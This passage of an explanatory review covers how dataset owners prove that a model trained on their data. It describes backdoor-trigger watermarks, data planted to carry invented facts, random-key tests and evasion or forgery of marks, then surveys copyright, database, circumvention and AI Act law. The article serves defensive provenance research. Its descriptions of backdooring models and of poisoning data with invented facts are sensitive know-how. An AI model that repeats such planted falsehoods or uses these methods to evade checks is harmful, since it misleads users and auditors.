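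Data owners can also insert invented facts. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) add plausible passages about something that doesn't exist, then ask the suspect model about it. A bird encyclopaedia, for example, might describe a made-up finch that nests in chimneys. The mark survived further pretraining and fine-tuning, and the owner needs no access to the model beyond asking it questions. But it raises the same objection as a backdoor, because an honest user's model may repeat the invention to people who believe it.

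### Comparing marks under the same conditions

Inventors of marks choose their own datasets, networks and training settings, so their results are hard to compare. Du and colleagues tested eight kinds of mark in the same way on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of celebrity faces, using ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks. On CIFAR-10, they also tested three methods that need no marks and look for signs of the original data in the network's behaviour. The table shows audit accuracy, which is how often a method correctly detects the mark or the data, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% of images marked.

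| Method | Audit accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Solid trigger, one target label | 96.9 |
| Radioactive data | 96.0 |
| Change of colour or style | 95.2 |
| Trigger, random labels | 88.4 |
| Solid trigger, correct labels | 84.5 |
| Untargeted, correct labels | 84.2 |
| No marks, distance to decision boundary | 82.4 |
| No marks, network outputs | 72.3 and 76.4 |

The best mark therefore beat the best unmarked method by 14.5 points. The gap is probably larger for an owner with black-box access, because the best unmarked method needs the network's weights to reach 82.4%. It uses them to measure how far each picture is from the point where the network would change its answer. The methods that used only the network's outputs did worse. Backdoors that keep the labels correct were only about two to five points better than the best unmarked method, and their audit accuracy fell as low as 73.8% with VGG-19.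 Radioactive data also keeps the labels correct and did much better, but Du and colleagues note that it typically requires information about the network's structure or weights.

The share of marked images made little difference to audit accuracy. For the solid trigger with one target label, accuracy was 96.0% when 1% of images were marked and 96.9% when 10% were.

Du and colleagues found that the solid trigger reduced ResNet-18's accuracy by 7.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on CIFAR-100. For the same type of mark, Li and colleagues had reported a drop of only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 in 2022. Changing the colour or style reduced accuracy by up to 40 points, which rules it out for a dataset that people are meant to use.

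The marks may not have caused all of the accuracy loss seen with the backdoors. In the CIFAR-10 tests, accuracy fell by 7.2 points with 500 marked images and by 7.7 with 5,000. If the marks were causing the loss, ten times as many should have lowered accuracy noticeably more, so some other difference in training may be responsible. Estimates for other marks also vary from paper to paper. With one backdoor that keeps the correct labels, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 82.9% in the untargeted-watermark paper and 91.6% in the tests by Guo and colleagues, who used a different network. The bird group would have to measure the loss on its own photographs, with the networks its researchers use.

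### Marks and differential privacy

Group privacy implies that DP-SGD can hide a single photograph but not necessarily a mark that thousands of photographs share. Du and colleagues tested something very close to this by flipping, cropping and masking marked images, adding random noise to them, and then training networks on them with DP-SGD at two noise levels. Marking 10% of CIFAR-10's training images means marking 5,000 of them.

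For ResNet-18 with the solid trigger, audit accuracy fell from 96.9% to 92.3% at the lower noise level and to 96.0% at the higher one. The network's own accuracy fell from 83.4% to about 51% and 53%, respectively. Du and colleagues report that, across all their tests, audits lost at most 5.6 points while the network lost about 33. Both figures are for radioactive data on CIFAR-100, but the 5.6-point loss occurred at the lower noise level and the loss of about 33 points at the higher one, where the audit lost 4.2 points.

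The individual numbers need some caution. The detailed results include an audit loss of 7.4 points for a change of style, which exceeds the 5.6, and they give identical accuracies, to two decimal places, for three different combinations of dataset and network, which looks like a copying error. The general pattern is still clear, and it agrees with the arithmetic of DP-SGD. A company that used this much noise to hide its use of the bird collection would ruin its classifier before it hid the mark. The noise multipliers were 0.8 and 1.0, well below the 4 in the earlier worked example, so a stricter guarantee could hide more, presumably with an even greater loss of accuracy.

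### Video and distilled datasets

By 2026, researchers had developed marks for images, text, graphs, music, tables and medical scans. *VICTOR* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended them to video recognition. Trainers typically sample a few frames from each clip and crop them, so a mark in only one place or moment may never reach the network. *VICTOR* adds a smooth random texture to every frame of the clips it marks and leaves their labels correct.

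The owner trains a network and picks the clips where adding the texture changes the network's predictions most. The owner then publishes some of these clips with the texture and others in their original form, keeping the other version of each private. A network trained on the published textured clips should be about as confident on them as on their private originals, whereas the texture should disrupt an unrelated network's predictions. The clips published in their original form help set the threshold for identifying misuse. The method identified misuse with up to 100% accuracy when 1% of the videos were altered.

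Liang and colleagues mark distilled datasets, which are small synthetic collections that train a network almost as well as the much larger ones they replace. Distilled datasets are easy to copy, and their images may keep little of any mark in the originals, so Liang and colleagues add the mark after distillation. They give some images in each class the same unusual feature and leave the labels correct. A network trained on the result does slightly better on test images with that feature. To detect this, the owner compares the network's answers with those of reference models whose training data the owner knows.

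A second layer of marks differs for each recipient, so the suspect model's answers can also indicate whose copy leaked. Like ordinary per-recipient watermarks, these marks work only for restricted datasets, but the owner doesn't have to find the leaked files to read them.

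## How strong is the evidence from a suspect model?

Tests for backdoor watermarks have produced p-values as small as 10⁻¹⁸¹, but even a value that small is only as reliable as the assumption about how an innocent classifier would respond. A court or auditor would want to know how often the bird group's test accuses innocent companies, whether somebody else could claim the same mark, and whether the test works on the classifier as the company deploys it, through the interface that customers get.

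Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Data Taggants*, object that nobody has proved the assumption behind the usual backdoor test, which is that an innocent classifier's response to the trigger stays below the chosen margin. Suppose the group's trigger is a small yellow square and its target label is "goldfinch". An innocent classifier might associate yellow with goldfinches, so that adding the square raises its goldfinch probability by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With a margin of 0.2 and 100 test pictures, the test statistic is

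(0.3 − 0.2) / (0.2 / √100) = 5,

and the p-value is about one in a million. Testing more pictures would make it smaller still, although the company did nothing wrong.

The owner sets the margin by hand, and the test's result can depend on it. In Li and colleagues' experiments with untargeted marks on CIFAR-10, the test for their correct-label version gave a positive result for a trigger other than the owner's when the margin was below 0.15. A larger margin avoids this but makes the test more likely to miss real misuse.

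### Membership inference without a mark

Many owners have already released their data unmarked, so membership inference is the main test left to them. To measure the test's false-positive rate directly, the group would have to retrain the company's classifier many times without the bird photographs. It doesn't know the rest of the training data or the training procedure, and even if it did, retraining a large commercial model would cost too much. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual substitutes for retraining don't work either.

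The group might run the test on photographs that the company can't have used, such as ones taken after it finished training. If the test flags few of them, its false-positive rate seems low. But newer photographs may show different places and seasons, which alone may change how the classifier responds. The group also has only one classifier to examine. Suppose half of all innocent classifiers would be very confident about one particular photograph, and none would be confident about any other. The false-positive rate for that photograph is 50%, but a check on the others would give an estimate of zero.

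Another substitute is to hold back alternative versions of a work and test whether the model assigns the published one a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random and could equally have picked "Leo Osborne". A language model not trained on the books would still rate "Harry Potter" as more likely, because it would have learned the name from reviews, news stories and fan pages. Publishing a work changes what other people write, so the held-back version is no longer a fair comparison.

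Membership tests also often flag pictures that closely resemble training pictures but were not among them, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They describe an auditor who presents a positive result to a jury, and a company that replies by showing how often the same test is wrong about similar pictures. The bird group could easily face this reply if a photographer had given it one frame from a burst and sold the company another.

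Zhang and colleagues accept one kind of evidence from unmarked data against a generative model, which is that the model reproduces a long, unpredictable passage in response to a short prompt.

### A secret random choice as the comparison

The problem becomes manageable if the owner makes a random choice before release and keeps a record of it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a news site adds a random nine-digit number to each article. If it later suspects a language model, it measures how likely the model finds the true number and compares this with the model's scores for the other possible numbers. A model with no connection to the article has no information about which number the site drew, so the true one is no more likely to rank near the top than any other. With *N* possible numbers, the probability that the true one ranks among the top *k* is at most

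*k* / *N*.

This holds no matter how strangely the model behaves, because the randomness comes from the owner's draw, not the company's training. The number should also be meaningless and hidden from readers, so that nobody quotes it elsewhere.

Radioactive data similarly relies on a secret random direction, but the reliable form of that test requires the network's weights. Bouaziz and colleagues designed a version for black-box access. Their secret keys are images of random static, each paired with a random label. The owner slightly alters about 0.1% of the dataset, keeping its labels correct, so that a network trained on the dataset tends to assign each key image its secret label.

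Even if an innocent classifier labels every patch of static "goldfinch", it will match only the keys whose random label is "goldfinch". With 200 species, it has a 1/200 chance of matching each key and a probability of about 0.000015 of matching three or more out of ten. The group can run this test even if the interface returns only a species name.

In their ImageNet experiments, Bouaziz and colleagues generated 20 keys and kept the ten that worked best with their own network. This weakens the guarantee a little, because the selected labels are no longer strictly random. The evidence was also weaker when the suspect network had a different design or training recipe from the owner's.

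### Ranking the owner's key

Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, use a random key to test language models. The owner rewrites the documents with a green-list watermark before release. To test a model, the owner feeds it the rewritten text and checks, at each position, whether the token it considers most likely to come next is green. The owner then repeats the count with many other random keys, each of which defines different green lists. If the owner's key has rank *r* among *M* keys, then

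*p* = *r* / *M*.

A key that ranks first among 1,000 gives a p-value of 0.001, and one that ranks fortieth gives 0.04. The owner doesn't need a formula for how many green tokens to expect from a model that wasn't trained on the data. This is useful because Kirchenbauer and colleagues found signs that the standard formula can fail when a particular model, text and key interact. They used a million keys, so their smallest exact p-value is 10⁻⁶.

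For the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, on 131 million tokens in each run. Most of the tokens were ordinary text, and the rest came from 1,500 documents about invented people and events. The researchers divided these documents into 2, 4, 8 or 16 groups, gave each group its own key, and varied how often each document appeared in training. Text marked with any one key made up about 0.05% to 6.3% of the training tokens. They also trained twin models on the same documents without marks.

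The AUC in the table compares the scores of models trained on the marked text with those of models trained on the unmarked version. The p-values are typical values, and those below 10⁻⁶ are extrapolated.

| Marked with one key (share of tokens) | Planned repetitions | AUC | Typical p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 0.86% | 4 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 0.83% | 8 | 1.00 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.80% | 16 | 1.00 | 10⁻²¹ |
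| 6.3% | 16 | 1.00 | 10⁻⁸⁷ |

Detection was close to chance at the lowest exposure and perfect at the highest. The share of marked text is nearly the same in the middle three rows, but the evidence is far stronger when training repeats a small text many times than when it repeats a larger one a few times. This puts text owners at a disadvantage, since developers often go through a large collection only a few times, as Google did with VaultGemma.

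Kirchenbauer and colleagues also trained models on 10.49 billion tokens, of which marked text made up between 0.005% and 0.077%. When the marked text appeared once, the test couldn't distinguish these models from matching unmarked models. When it appeared 16 times, models trained from random weights reached the smallest possible p-value of 10⁻⁶, while models that started from the pretrained Qwen3 gave typical values of 0.007 or 0.0002, depending on how the repetitions were spaced. Each setting had only two marked and two unmarked models.

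Some keys also give misleadingly high scores. In these experiments, one key consistently scored higher than another even on models that had not been trained on marked text. This is consistent with the guarantee, which is an average over all the keys the owner might have drawn. But an owner has only one key, or a few, and if that key scores high on a popular pretrained model, it may wrongly implicate every company that builds on that model. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest checking keys on representative models and choosing ones that give no false signal. They saw little if any difference between the keys in the models trained from random weights.

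Ordinary membership tests detected the training better than the watermark did. Adding up a model's errors over all the documents in a group identified the fine-tuned models almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98 even at the lowest exposure. But these tests require the model's token probabilities. They also require either unpublished documents of the same kind, to set a threshold, or reference models trained with and without the data. An owner testing a commercial product usually doesn't have all of this, though researchers who control the training do. The watermark test's advantage is that its random key gives it a false-positive rate the owner can defend.

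The test doesn't fit every deployed model, however, because the owner needs the model's next-token prediction after every prefix of the marked text. If an interface provides one prediction at a time, half a million tokens of text could take about half a million queries. The test is also weaker because the owner doesn't know how the trainer cut and joined the documents. For text that made up 0.2% of the tokens and appeared twice, the AUC was 0.71 when the owner tested each document separately and nearly 1 when the text was arranged as it had been in training.

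### A proved limit on false accusations

Huang and colleagues, who hide a mark in pairs of words, can test a suspect model using only the text it writes. They ask the model for thousands of short texts and count how often words appear together. They check whether the words in each candidate pair appear together noticeably more often than in the original dataset, then compare the results for the secret pairs with those for the other candidates.

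Suppose there are 100,000 candidate pairs, of which 250 are secret, and 5% of all pairs pass the check. If the model has no connection to the marked data, the secret pairs are a random sample, so about 12 or 13 of them should pass. If 25 pass, the p-value is about 0.0009.

Huang and colleagues prove that for any collection of generated texts, and any threshold α,

Pr[*p* ≤ α] ≤ α,

where the probability is over the random draw of the secret pairs. The proof needs no assumption about the model's design, its training or the statistics of language. It assumes only that the owner drew the pairs at random and that the suspect's texts don't depend on the draw. In a check with 1,000 random keys on two unmarked models, the false-positive rate generally stayed at or below the stated level. By contrast, they found that the test used by STAMP, an earlier scheme that compares public and private rewritings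 of a text, could exceed its stated rate.

A model's texts could depend on the secret pairs even if the company never downloaded the dataset. Someone may have reposted the marked text on a website that the company crawled, or the company may have trained on the output of another model that had learned the mark. A small p-value is good evidence that marked data influenced the model, but it doesn't show how that happened or whether the company broke a licence.

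In the main experiments, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four language models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on sets of 1,000 exam questions. They detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 36 for the best earlier black-box method. They used 20,000 generated texts per test, though 5,000 were enough for a p-value below 0.01 with the model they examined most closely.

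The evidence weakened when Huang and colleagues mixed the questions with other text. When the questions made up 3.3% of the fine-tuning tokens, the median p-value was below 0.01 for three of the models and 0.044 for the fourth. At 0.7%, only the two largest models still gave significant results, with p-values of 0.014 and 0.048. The researchers did not test marks added during pretraining, where marked text would usually be a much smaller share of the data.

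### Tests that depend on stand-in models

Some other tests compare the suspect with a model that the owner does have. *Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) introduced SPECTRA, which uses a separate scoring model that was not trained on the owner's text. Before release, a language model writes ten paraphrases of each document. The scoring model rates each paraphrase by the probability it assigns to the least likely words, and the owner publishes one whose score is close to the original's.

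Training a model on the published version of a document should make that version less surprising to the model relative to the original, which stays private. To test a suspect model, the owner calculates the ratio of the two versions' surprise scores for each document, under both the suspect and the scoring model, and compares the ratios with a paired t-test. This requires the suspect's token probabilities, which a commercial interface may not provide. Shetty and colleagues suggest that a court-appointed arbiter could obtain them.

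The SPECTRA experiment used Pythia 410m, a small language model, further trained on 5 billion tokens of other text and a few hundred marked documents from each source. The table compares p-values for this model with those for the original Pythia, which was not trained on any of the marked text.

| Source | Trained on marked text | Not trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts (PubMed) | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.02 |
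| Wikipedia | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.02 |
| Hacker News | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.59 |
| Scientific papers (PeS2o) | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.003 |

The gap between the columns is very large, and SPECTRA needed only 100 to 150 documents to reach significance. But at the conventional threshold of 0.05, three of the four results for the untrained model would be false positives. Shetty and colleagues use a threshold of 0.0001 because a false accusation could have serious consequences. That is sensible, but four results from one untrained model can't show that the false-positive rate is one in 10,000. The p-value is valid only if an innocent suspect would have the same average ratio as the scoring model, which is again a guess about a model the owner can't train.

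*CertDW* (2025) addresses a different problem with testing deployed models. The company's system might alter the group's test pictures before classifying them, deliberately or not, and even small alterations can make earlier tests much less reliable. *CertDW* adds random noise to pictures and measures how stable a classifier's predictions remain. It compares the suspect's stability on marked pictures with that of several classifiers trained without the mark, and declares a match if the suspect is more stable than enough of them. *DSSmoothing* (2025) extends this approach to pretrained language models.

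*CertDW* is "certified" because its mark provably remains detectable if nobody changes the pixels by more than a fixed amount. This limits missed detections, whereas the theorem of Huang and colleagues limits false accusations. To trust a positive result from *CertDW*, a court would also have to accept that the benign classifiers resemble what an innocent company would have built. The group could make the comparison more convincing, though still not a guarantee, by training these classifiers in several designs and on several other bird collections.

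### Evasion and counterfeit marks

*Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that all 11 verification methods it tested could be evaded. A negative result therefore doesn't clear a company, but a positive one is no weaker as evidence, because evasion doesn't create marks in models that weren't trained on the dataset.

Counterfeit marks weaken a positive result. *Forging the Unforgeable* shows that someone other than the owner can forge a backdoor mark that passes verification. A rival could claim the bird collection, or the company could argue that the group invented its mark after the fact. The group can best answer either claim by proving that its mark came first.

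The group can get this proof by registering the mark before release without revealing it. It puts its key, test and threshold in a file, adds a long random string, and publishes a hash of the file with an independent timestamp. The hash keeps the key secret but would expose any later change to the file. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) describes a protocol of this kind for marks that identify models, and most of it would also suit datasets. In a dispute, each claimant reveals its registered file to an independent auditor, who runs exactly the test described in it.

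Registration also protects the company from an owner who searches for a favorable result. One of any 1,000 random keys will rank first, so an owner who chose a key after seeing the scores could report a p-value of 0.001 against any model. The protocol forbids such searches, retuning the test, and leaving out failed attempts. Failed attempts matter because an owner may test many companies. If an owner runs independent tests on 20 innocent companies, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% at a threshold of 0.05 and 2% at a threshold of 0.001.

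Under the protocol, the auditor may report that the evidence favours a claimant only if that claimant's test is the only one to succeed. The result is inconclusive if two claimants succeed or if they dispute which version of the model the auditor tested. An earlier timestamp isn't enough, so the auditor also looks at training records, licences and release dates. The group should therefore keep its original photographs and correspondence with photographers, because a rival would find these harder to produce than a key.

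### Testing without revealing the mark

Most tests send pictures containing the mark to the company's classifier, so the company may recognise the mark and remove it from the next version of its product. The group would then have little chance of repeating the test for a sceptical auditor. *ZeroMark* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to check for a backdoor mark without showing it to the company.

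1. Take an ordinary photograph and change it gradually until the classifier is on the verge of answering "goldfinch".
2. Make many small random changes to this borderline picture and record which ones tip the answer. Averaging them gives an estimate of the direction in which the goldfinch score rises fastest.
3. Compare this direction with the secret trigger, and with random patterns, on the group's own computer.

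Adding the trigger is an easy way to make a marked classifier answer "goldfinch", so the direction tends to resemble the trigger. Guo and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a 4-by-4-pixel trigger. About 26% of the directions for the target label resembled the trigger more closely than any direction for the other labels did. At that rate, the group would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such direction with ten photographs, if the results for each photograph are independent. The method works when the interface returns only a label, but estimating each direction takes many queries.

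Guo and colleagues finish with a t-test, so we again need to know how an innocent classifier would score. Ranking could also help here, provided the group drew its trigger at random. Once the group has estimated the directions, it can compare them with its own trigger and 999 random ones without sending the company another query.

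## What does the law add to each tool?

Even a perfect test shows only that a company trained on a dataset. To win in court, the bird group also needs a legal right that the training violated. It may own less of its collection than it assumes, because copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it. If 300 volunteers sent in pictures and only gave the group permission to publish them, the volunteers still own the copyright. Under US law, only an owner or an exclusive licensee can sue for infringement.

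### What a dataset owner can own

US copyright in a collection covers only the original selection and arrangement of its contents. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled that a rival could copy the listings in a telephone directory, despite the publisher's hard work, because facts have no author. If the group chose its photographs to show the plumages that beginners confuse, its choice is probably original, but if it kept every sharp picture it received and sorted them by species, it probably has no copyright in the collection. Species names are also facts, even if an expert took a long time to work them out.

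Written annotations have a stronger claim to copyright. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search engine with the help of Westlaw's headnotes. Thomson Reuters adds these short summaries of points of law to court decisions, in which it claims no copyright. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that the headnotes are creative enough for copyright, although editors generally follow the court's own language. The bird group would be in a similar position if it owned its annotations but not the photographs. The label "goldfinch" is too short for copyright, but a few sentences on how to tell one warbler from another could qualify.

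In the EU, the Database Directive (96/9) adds a separate right for anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database. For 15 years, the maker can forbid others to extract or reuse a substantial part, even if the collection isn't original. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this right in *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004) by excluding money spent on creating data. The group could therefore count the cost of gathering volunteers' pictures and checking their labels, but probably not the cost of taking its own pictures. In *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (2021), the Court also required that the extraction or reuse put the maker's chance of recovering the investment at risk, which is hard to show for a dataset that its owner gives away. Makers based outside the EU generally don't get the right, and the US has no equivalent.

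### Breach of licence and infringement of copyright

A research-only licence can be a contract, which lets the group sue for breach even if no copyright covers the data. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this for an airline's flight data in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015). But a contract binds only those who accept it, and a company that took the photographs from a mirror site may never have done so. In the US, the company may also argue that federal copyright law overrides a contract claim that merely repeats a copyright claim.

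Because the licence is also a permission to copy, anyone who copies the photographs beyond its limits may infringe copyright, whether or not they agreed to its terms. A US appeals court applied this reasoning to free open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008).

However, a company that has not agreed to a contract has to follow a "non-commercial" term only if training needs the copyright owner's permission. Creative Commons licences, which many public datasets use, state that they do not apply where a copyright exception covers the use.

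### Encryption and the ban on circumvention

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Its definition of circumvention includes decrypting a work without the copyright owner's authority. Even weak encryption qualifies if people ordinarily need something such as an authorised key to access the work. US courts applied the section to DVD encryption after a teenager had helped to break it, so a weak image-scrambling scheme might also count.

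The ban on circumvention adds nothing if the group publishes its key, because everyone then decrypts with permission. It also doesn't apply to an approved researcher who unlocks the photographs properly and later trains a commercial classifier on them. That researcher has broken the terms of access but hasn't circumvented the encryption, and a company that receives the unlocked files hasn't circumvented it either. The law is less certain if the company uses a leaked key, because US trial courts disagree about whether using someone else's valid password is circumvention.

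The section is most useful against a company that breaks the encryption. Such a company might be liable even if its training is lawful. The Ninth Circuit ruled in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) that circumventing an access control can be unlawful without any copyright infringement, although the Federal Circuit had earlier required a connection between the two. Anyone injured by the circumvention can sue, so the group might have a claim even if the volunteers own the photographs, provided the volunteers authorised the encryption. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years, and those for text and data mining cover academic research on films and e-books, not commercial training.

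Article 6 of the EU's Directive 2001/29 is broader in one respect, because it covers measures that restrict acts the rightholder hasn't authorised, including encryption, scrambling or any "other transformation" of a work. It also expressly extends to the database right. This wording could cover unlearnable examples with a key, which fit the US section less well because anyone can view the pictures. Article 6 also requires that the company know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that it is circumventing the measure.

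In the US, a request not to train is not enough to support a circumvention claim. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed such a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis, which had sued OpenAI for ignoring robots.txt, a file that tells web crawlers which pages to avoid. He compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. Other publishers are still bringing such claims. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that Canadian news publishers included them in a suit against Anthropic in October 2026.

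### Watermarks as rights-management information

Section 1202 protects information that accompanies a work, such as its title, its owner's name, the terms for using it, or a number that refers to any of these. Article 7 of Directive 2001/29 gives similar protection and also covers the database right. A watermark that hides the number of the group's public licence record in each photograph fits both definitions well. A secret pattern of +1s and −1s fits less well, because only the group can recognise it, so it may convey no information to anyone else.

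The company breaks the US rule only if it removes or alters the information intentionally, without permission, and with at least reasonable grounds to know that doing so will enable or conceal an infringement. Routine image processing often won't meet this test. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), photographers complained that CoreLogic's software stripped the identifying data from their pictures of houses. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them because they hadn't shown that CoreLogic knew this would help anyone to infringe. If the bird company's software damages the watermark as a side effect of shrinking every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, the group would have the same difficulty proving what the company knew. Training a classifier doesn't remove the watermark either, even if the classifier fails to reproduce it, because the image file is unchanged.

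Several courts have applied section 1202 to AI training, with different results. *The Intercept*, a news site, alleged that OpenAI used text-extraction programs that left out authors' names and copyright notices. Judge Jed Rakoff let the removal claim proceed and explained in February 2025 that the alleged injury was close enough to ordinary copyright infringement. Another judge in the same court had dismissed a comparable claim by Raw Story in November 2024 because the publisher hadn't shown concrete harm from the removal.

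A ruling for Meta in June 2025 is more serious for dataset owners. Authors had accused the company of stripping copyright notices from books before training its Llama models on them. Judge Vince Chhabria had already found that the training was fair use on the evidence before him, so he concluded that removing the notices couldn't have concealed infringement, because there was none. If other courts agree, the watermark rule, like the licence, will depend on whether the training is fair use.

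Section 1202 also prohibits knowingly supplying false ownership information to help or hide infringement. This might apply to a rival who adds a counterfeit mark to the bird collection and claims the collection as its own.

### Differential privacy

None of these four provisions gives DP a comparable role, because DP-SGD doesn't restrict access to the photographs or identify their owners. A company that leaves out the clipping and noise hasn't bypassed anything the group put in place. The group could require DP in its licence, but the law would treat that requirement like any other contract term.

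DP has some standing in privacy law and policy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to information that can no longer identify a person, and a DP guarantee may help a hospital argue that its statistics meet that standard. In 2025, the US standards agency NIST published guidelines for evaluating DP guarantees. Both the regulation and the guidelines concern personal information, and a breach of someone's privacy doesn't give a dataset's owner a copyright claim.

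In copyright disputes, DP is more likely to help the trainer. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court thinks Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini model. The opinion doesn't bind the court, but the risk of liability gives developers a reason to suppress copying. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI promise safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training material. DP could be one of these safeguards, though the code doesn't require it.

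### Inspection of training data in court

The case against ordinary watermarks assumes that infringers never disclose their training data. In a US lawsuit they often have to, because each side can demand relevant documents and files from the other. In November 2024, lawyers for *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on machines that OpenAI provided. (OpenAI's engineers then accidentally erased some of the results.)

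The trial judge in the ROSS case also decided the question of copying from the training files, without having to infer it from the search engine's answers. ROSS's contractor had written about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from court decisions, and ROSS used them to train the engine. ROSS's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that the questions closely resembled. The judge compared each headnote with the corresponding question and court decision, and found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 headnotes. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he called the resemblance "strong circumstantial evidence of actual copying".

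With the company's files, the bird group could use the simplest tools available. Before releasing the photographs, it could publish or register a hash of each one, which for 100,000 photographs takes up about 3.2 megabytes. A matching hash identifies an exact copy almost beyond doubt. Resizing a picture changes its hash completely, so to find altered copies the group would need an ordinary watermark or a perceptual hash, which changes little when the picture changes little. The literature's objection to watermarking does not apply at this stage, because the detector has the pixels it needs.

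The group needs some evidence before it can get access to the company's records. A US court will dismiss a complaint that doesn't make infringement plausible, usually before the group sees any files. In the EU, Directive 2004/48 lets a court order the other side to produce evidence once the claimant has presented reasonably available evidence of its own. A dataset watermark could be most valuable at this stage, because the classifier's answers would only have to persuade a judge to order the company to open its records, not prove the group's whole case.

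Where a model was trained also matters, and a watermark can't show that. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. Simmons & Simmons' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that Getty's claims included copying during training and extracting a substantial part of its database. By trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK. The case summary *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* records that Getty therefore abandoned the training claim, which also ended the database claim. The judgment treats Getty's images as part of the training data, so stronger proof that they were used wouldn't have saved either claim.

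### Public summaries and opt-outs

The EU also requires some disclosure without a lawsuit. Under Article 53 of its AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

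Under the Commission's template for the summary, providers must name large public datasets but need only describe smaller ones in general terms. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as images, used to train the model. Measured by file size, the bird group's 50 gigabytes would pass this threshold only if the provider used less than about 1.7 terabytes of public images in total. The duty to publish a summary doesn't cover the company's bird classifier, because it does one narrow task and is not a general-purpose model. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, also requires public summaries of training data, but only for generative AI.

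The EU's opt-out rules suit the group's aims unusually well. Under Article 3 of Directive 2019/790, research organisations may copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) if they have lawful access to them, and rightholders can't opt out. Article 4 gives everyone else a similar freedom unless the rightholder has expressly reserved the right, in a machine-readable way if the work is online. The group can therefore keep its collection open to universities and close it to the company, if mining includes AI training. The AI Act implies that it does, because it requires the company to have a copyright policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

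An ordinary licence page may not be enough. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit, for copying one of his pictures while compiling a dataset of nearly six billion image-text pairs. The picture agency's website prohibited automated downloading in plain English. In December 2025, a Hamburg appeals court ruled for LAION and found that this wording wasn't machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made the copy. Software can read plain English much better now, so a court might decide differently about a download in 2026, but the group would be unwise to rely on that.

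The group could put a reservation in its website's robots.txt file, but the file wouldn't accompany copies on other sites. Metadata inside each photograph would stay with the copies but is easy to strip. A watermark can survive more processing, but it can express a reservation only if trainers have software to read it, and a public detector helps anyone who wants to remove the mark. The group could use one public watermark for the reservation and keep a second one secret as evidence.

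### Does training infringe copyright at all?

US courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted works is legal (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). The main defence is fair use, for which judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight new AI copyright lawsuits that month.

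In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and Mills reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta in another case, but largely because the authors who sued presented little evidence of harm to their sales. He thought training without permission would often be unlawful because a model can flood the market with competing works, a theory known as market dilution.

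The ROSS decision reached the opposite result. Montgomery-Reeves presents it as an ordinary copyright dispute, in which ROSS used the headnotes for a "highly similar purpose" and hoped to compete directly with their owner. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* reports that, before the ruling, Thomson Reuters also argued that ROSS obtained the material through a contractor after failing to get a licence, and that this harmed an emerging market for training data. ROSS replied that its use "radically promoted scientific progress", as quoted in Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025).

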